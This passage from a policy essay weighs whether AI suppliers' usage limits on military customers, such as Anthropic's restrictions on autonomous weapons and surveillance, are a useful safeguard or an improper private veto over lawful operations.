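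NSPM-11 could also help researchers who study oversight, because it directs agencies to prioritise research that makes AI more reliable, steerable and controllable. A DARPA programme manager who wanted to add the two-second stopping metric could cite this presidential policy in support.

### Safeguard or veto

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, makes the best case against suppliers' limits. Its senior fellow Joel Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that it can't expect to become part of military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. A company could also choose limits that nobody would admire, such as refusing to let its drones defend a country where it hopes to sell cars.

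In October, 17 former national security officials told the appeals court that no company can promise to develop its products safely "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation", according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. A supplier often knows more than its customer about how its software fails. If it could lose every defence contract by disclosing a limit, it has a reason to keep quiet about its doubts, and the department may then discover the failures while using the software.

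Whether a supplier's condition amounts to a veto depends largely on when the supplier makes its decision. Suppose a small firm licenses truck-recognition software to the search drone's builder on condition that an operator approves each attack. The builder knows this before signing and can buy from someone else, so "veto" is too strong a word for the condition. But if a commander had to telephone the firm for permission while a truck drove towards a village, the firm would be part of the decision to attack. Anthropic's reported remark about calls in real time is therefore the government's best evidence, although it concerned exceptions to a published limit, and the court record does not show that such a call ever took place.

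The number of suppliers also matters. Hegseth said many other vendors would accept his terms, which weakens the claim that Anthropic had a veto, since the department could replace Claude. But replacing it quickly was harder. Freedom Bunker, citing a CNBC report, says the Pentagon used Anthropic's models in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed, and the department allowed itself up to 180 days to remove them. A limit that is harmless at signing can become a constraint once a military depends on the product. Buying from several suppliers would reduce that problem without a ban on limits.

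Anthropic also had different kinds of reasons for its two limits. It said that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare, which tests can check. A supplier with that concern should publish the error rate it would accept, and the department could then show that a later model had met it. The limit on surveillance was partly about reliability but mainly about the law, which Anthropic thought had not kept up with what AI makes possible. Tests can't settle whether the law is adequate. That is up to Congress, and the argument that elected officials should set the terms of war supports a statute at least as well as it supports an order from the Secretary.

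Suppliers' limits are a weak safeguard. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce its limits and couldn't see whether the department was respecting them. It gave up most of its other restrictions during the negotiations, and a company short of money could give up the rest. If the firm with the truck-recognition software refuses to drop its condition and a competitor has none, the armed drone will still fly with the competitor's software, which may be worse.
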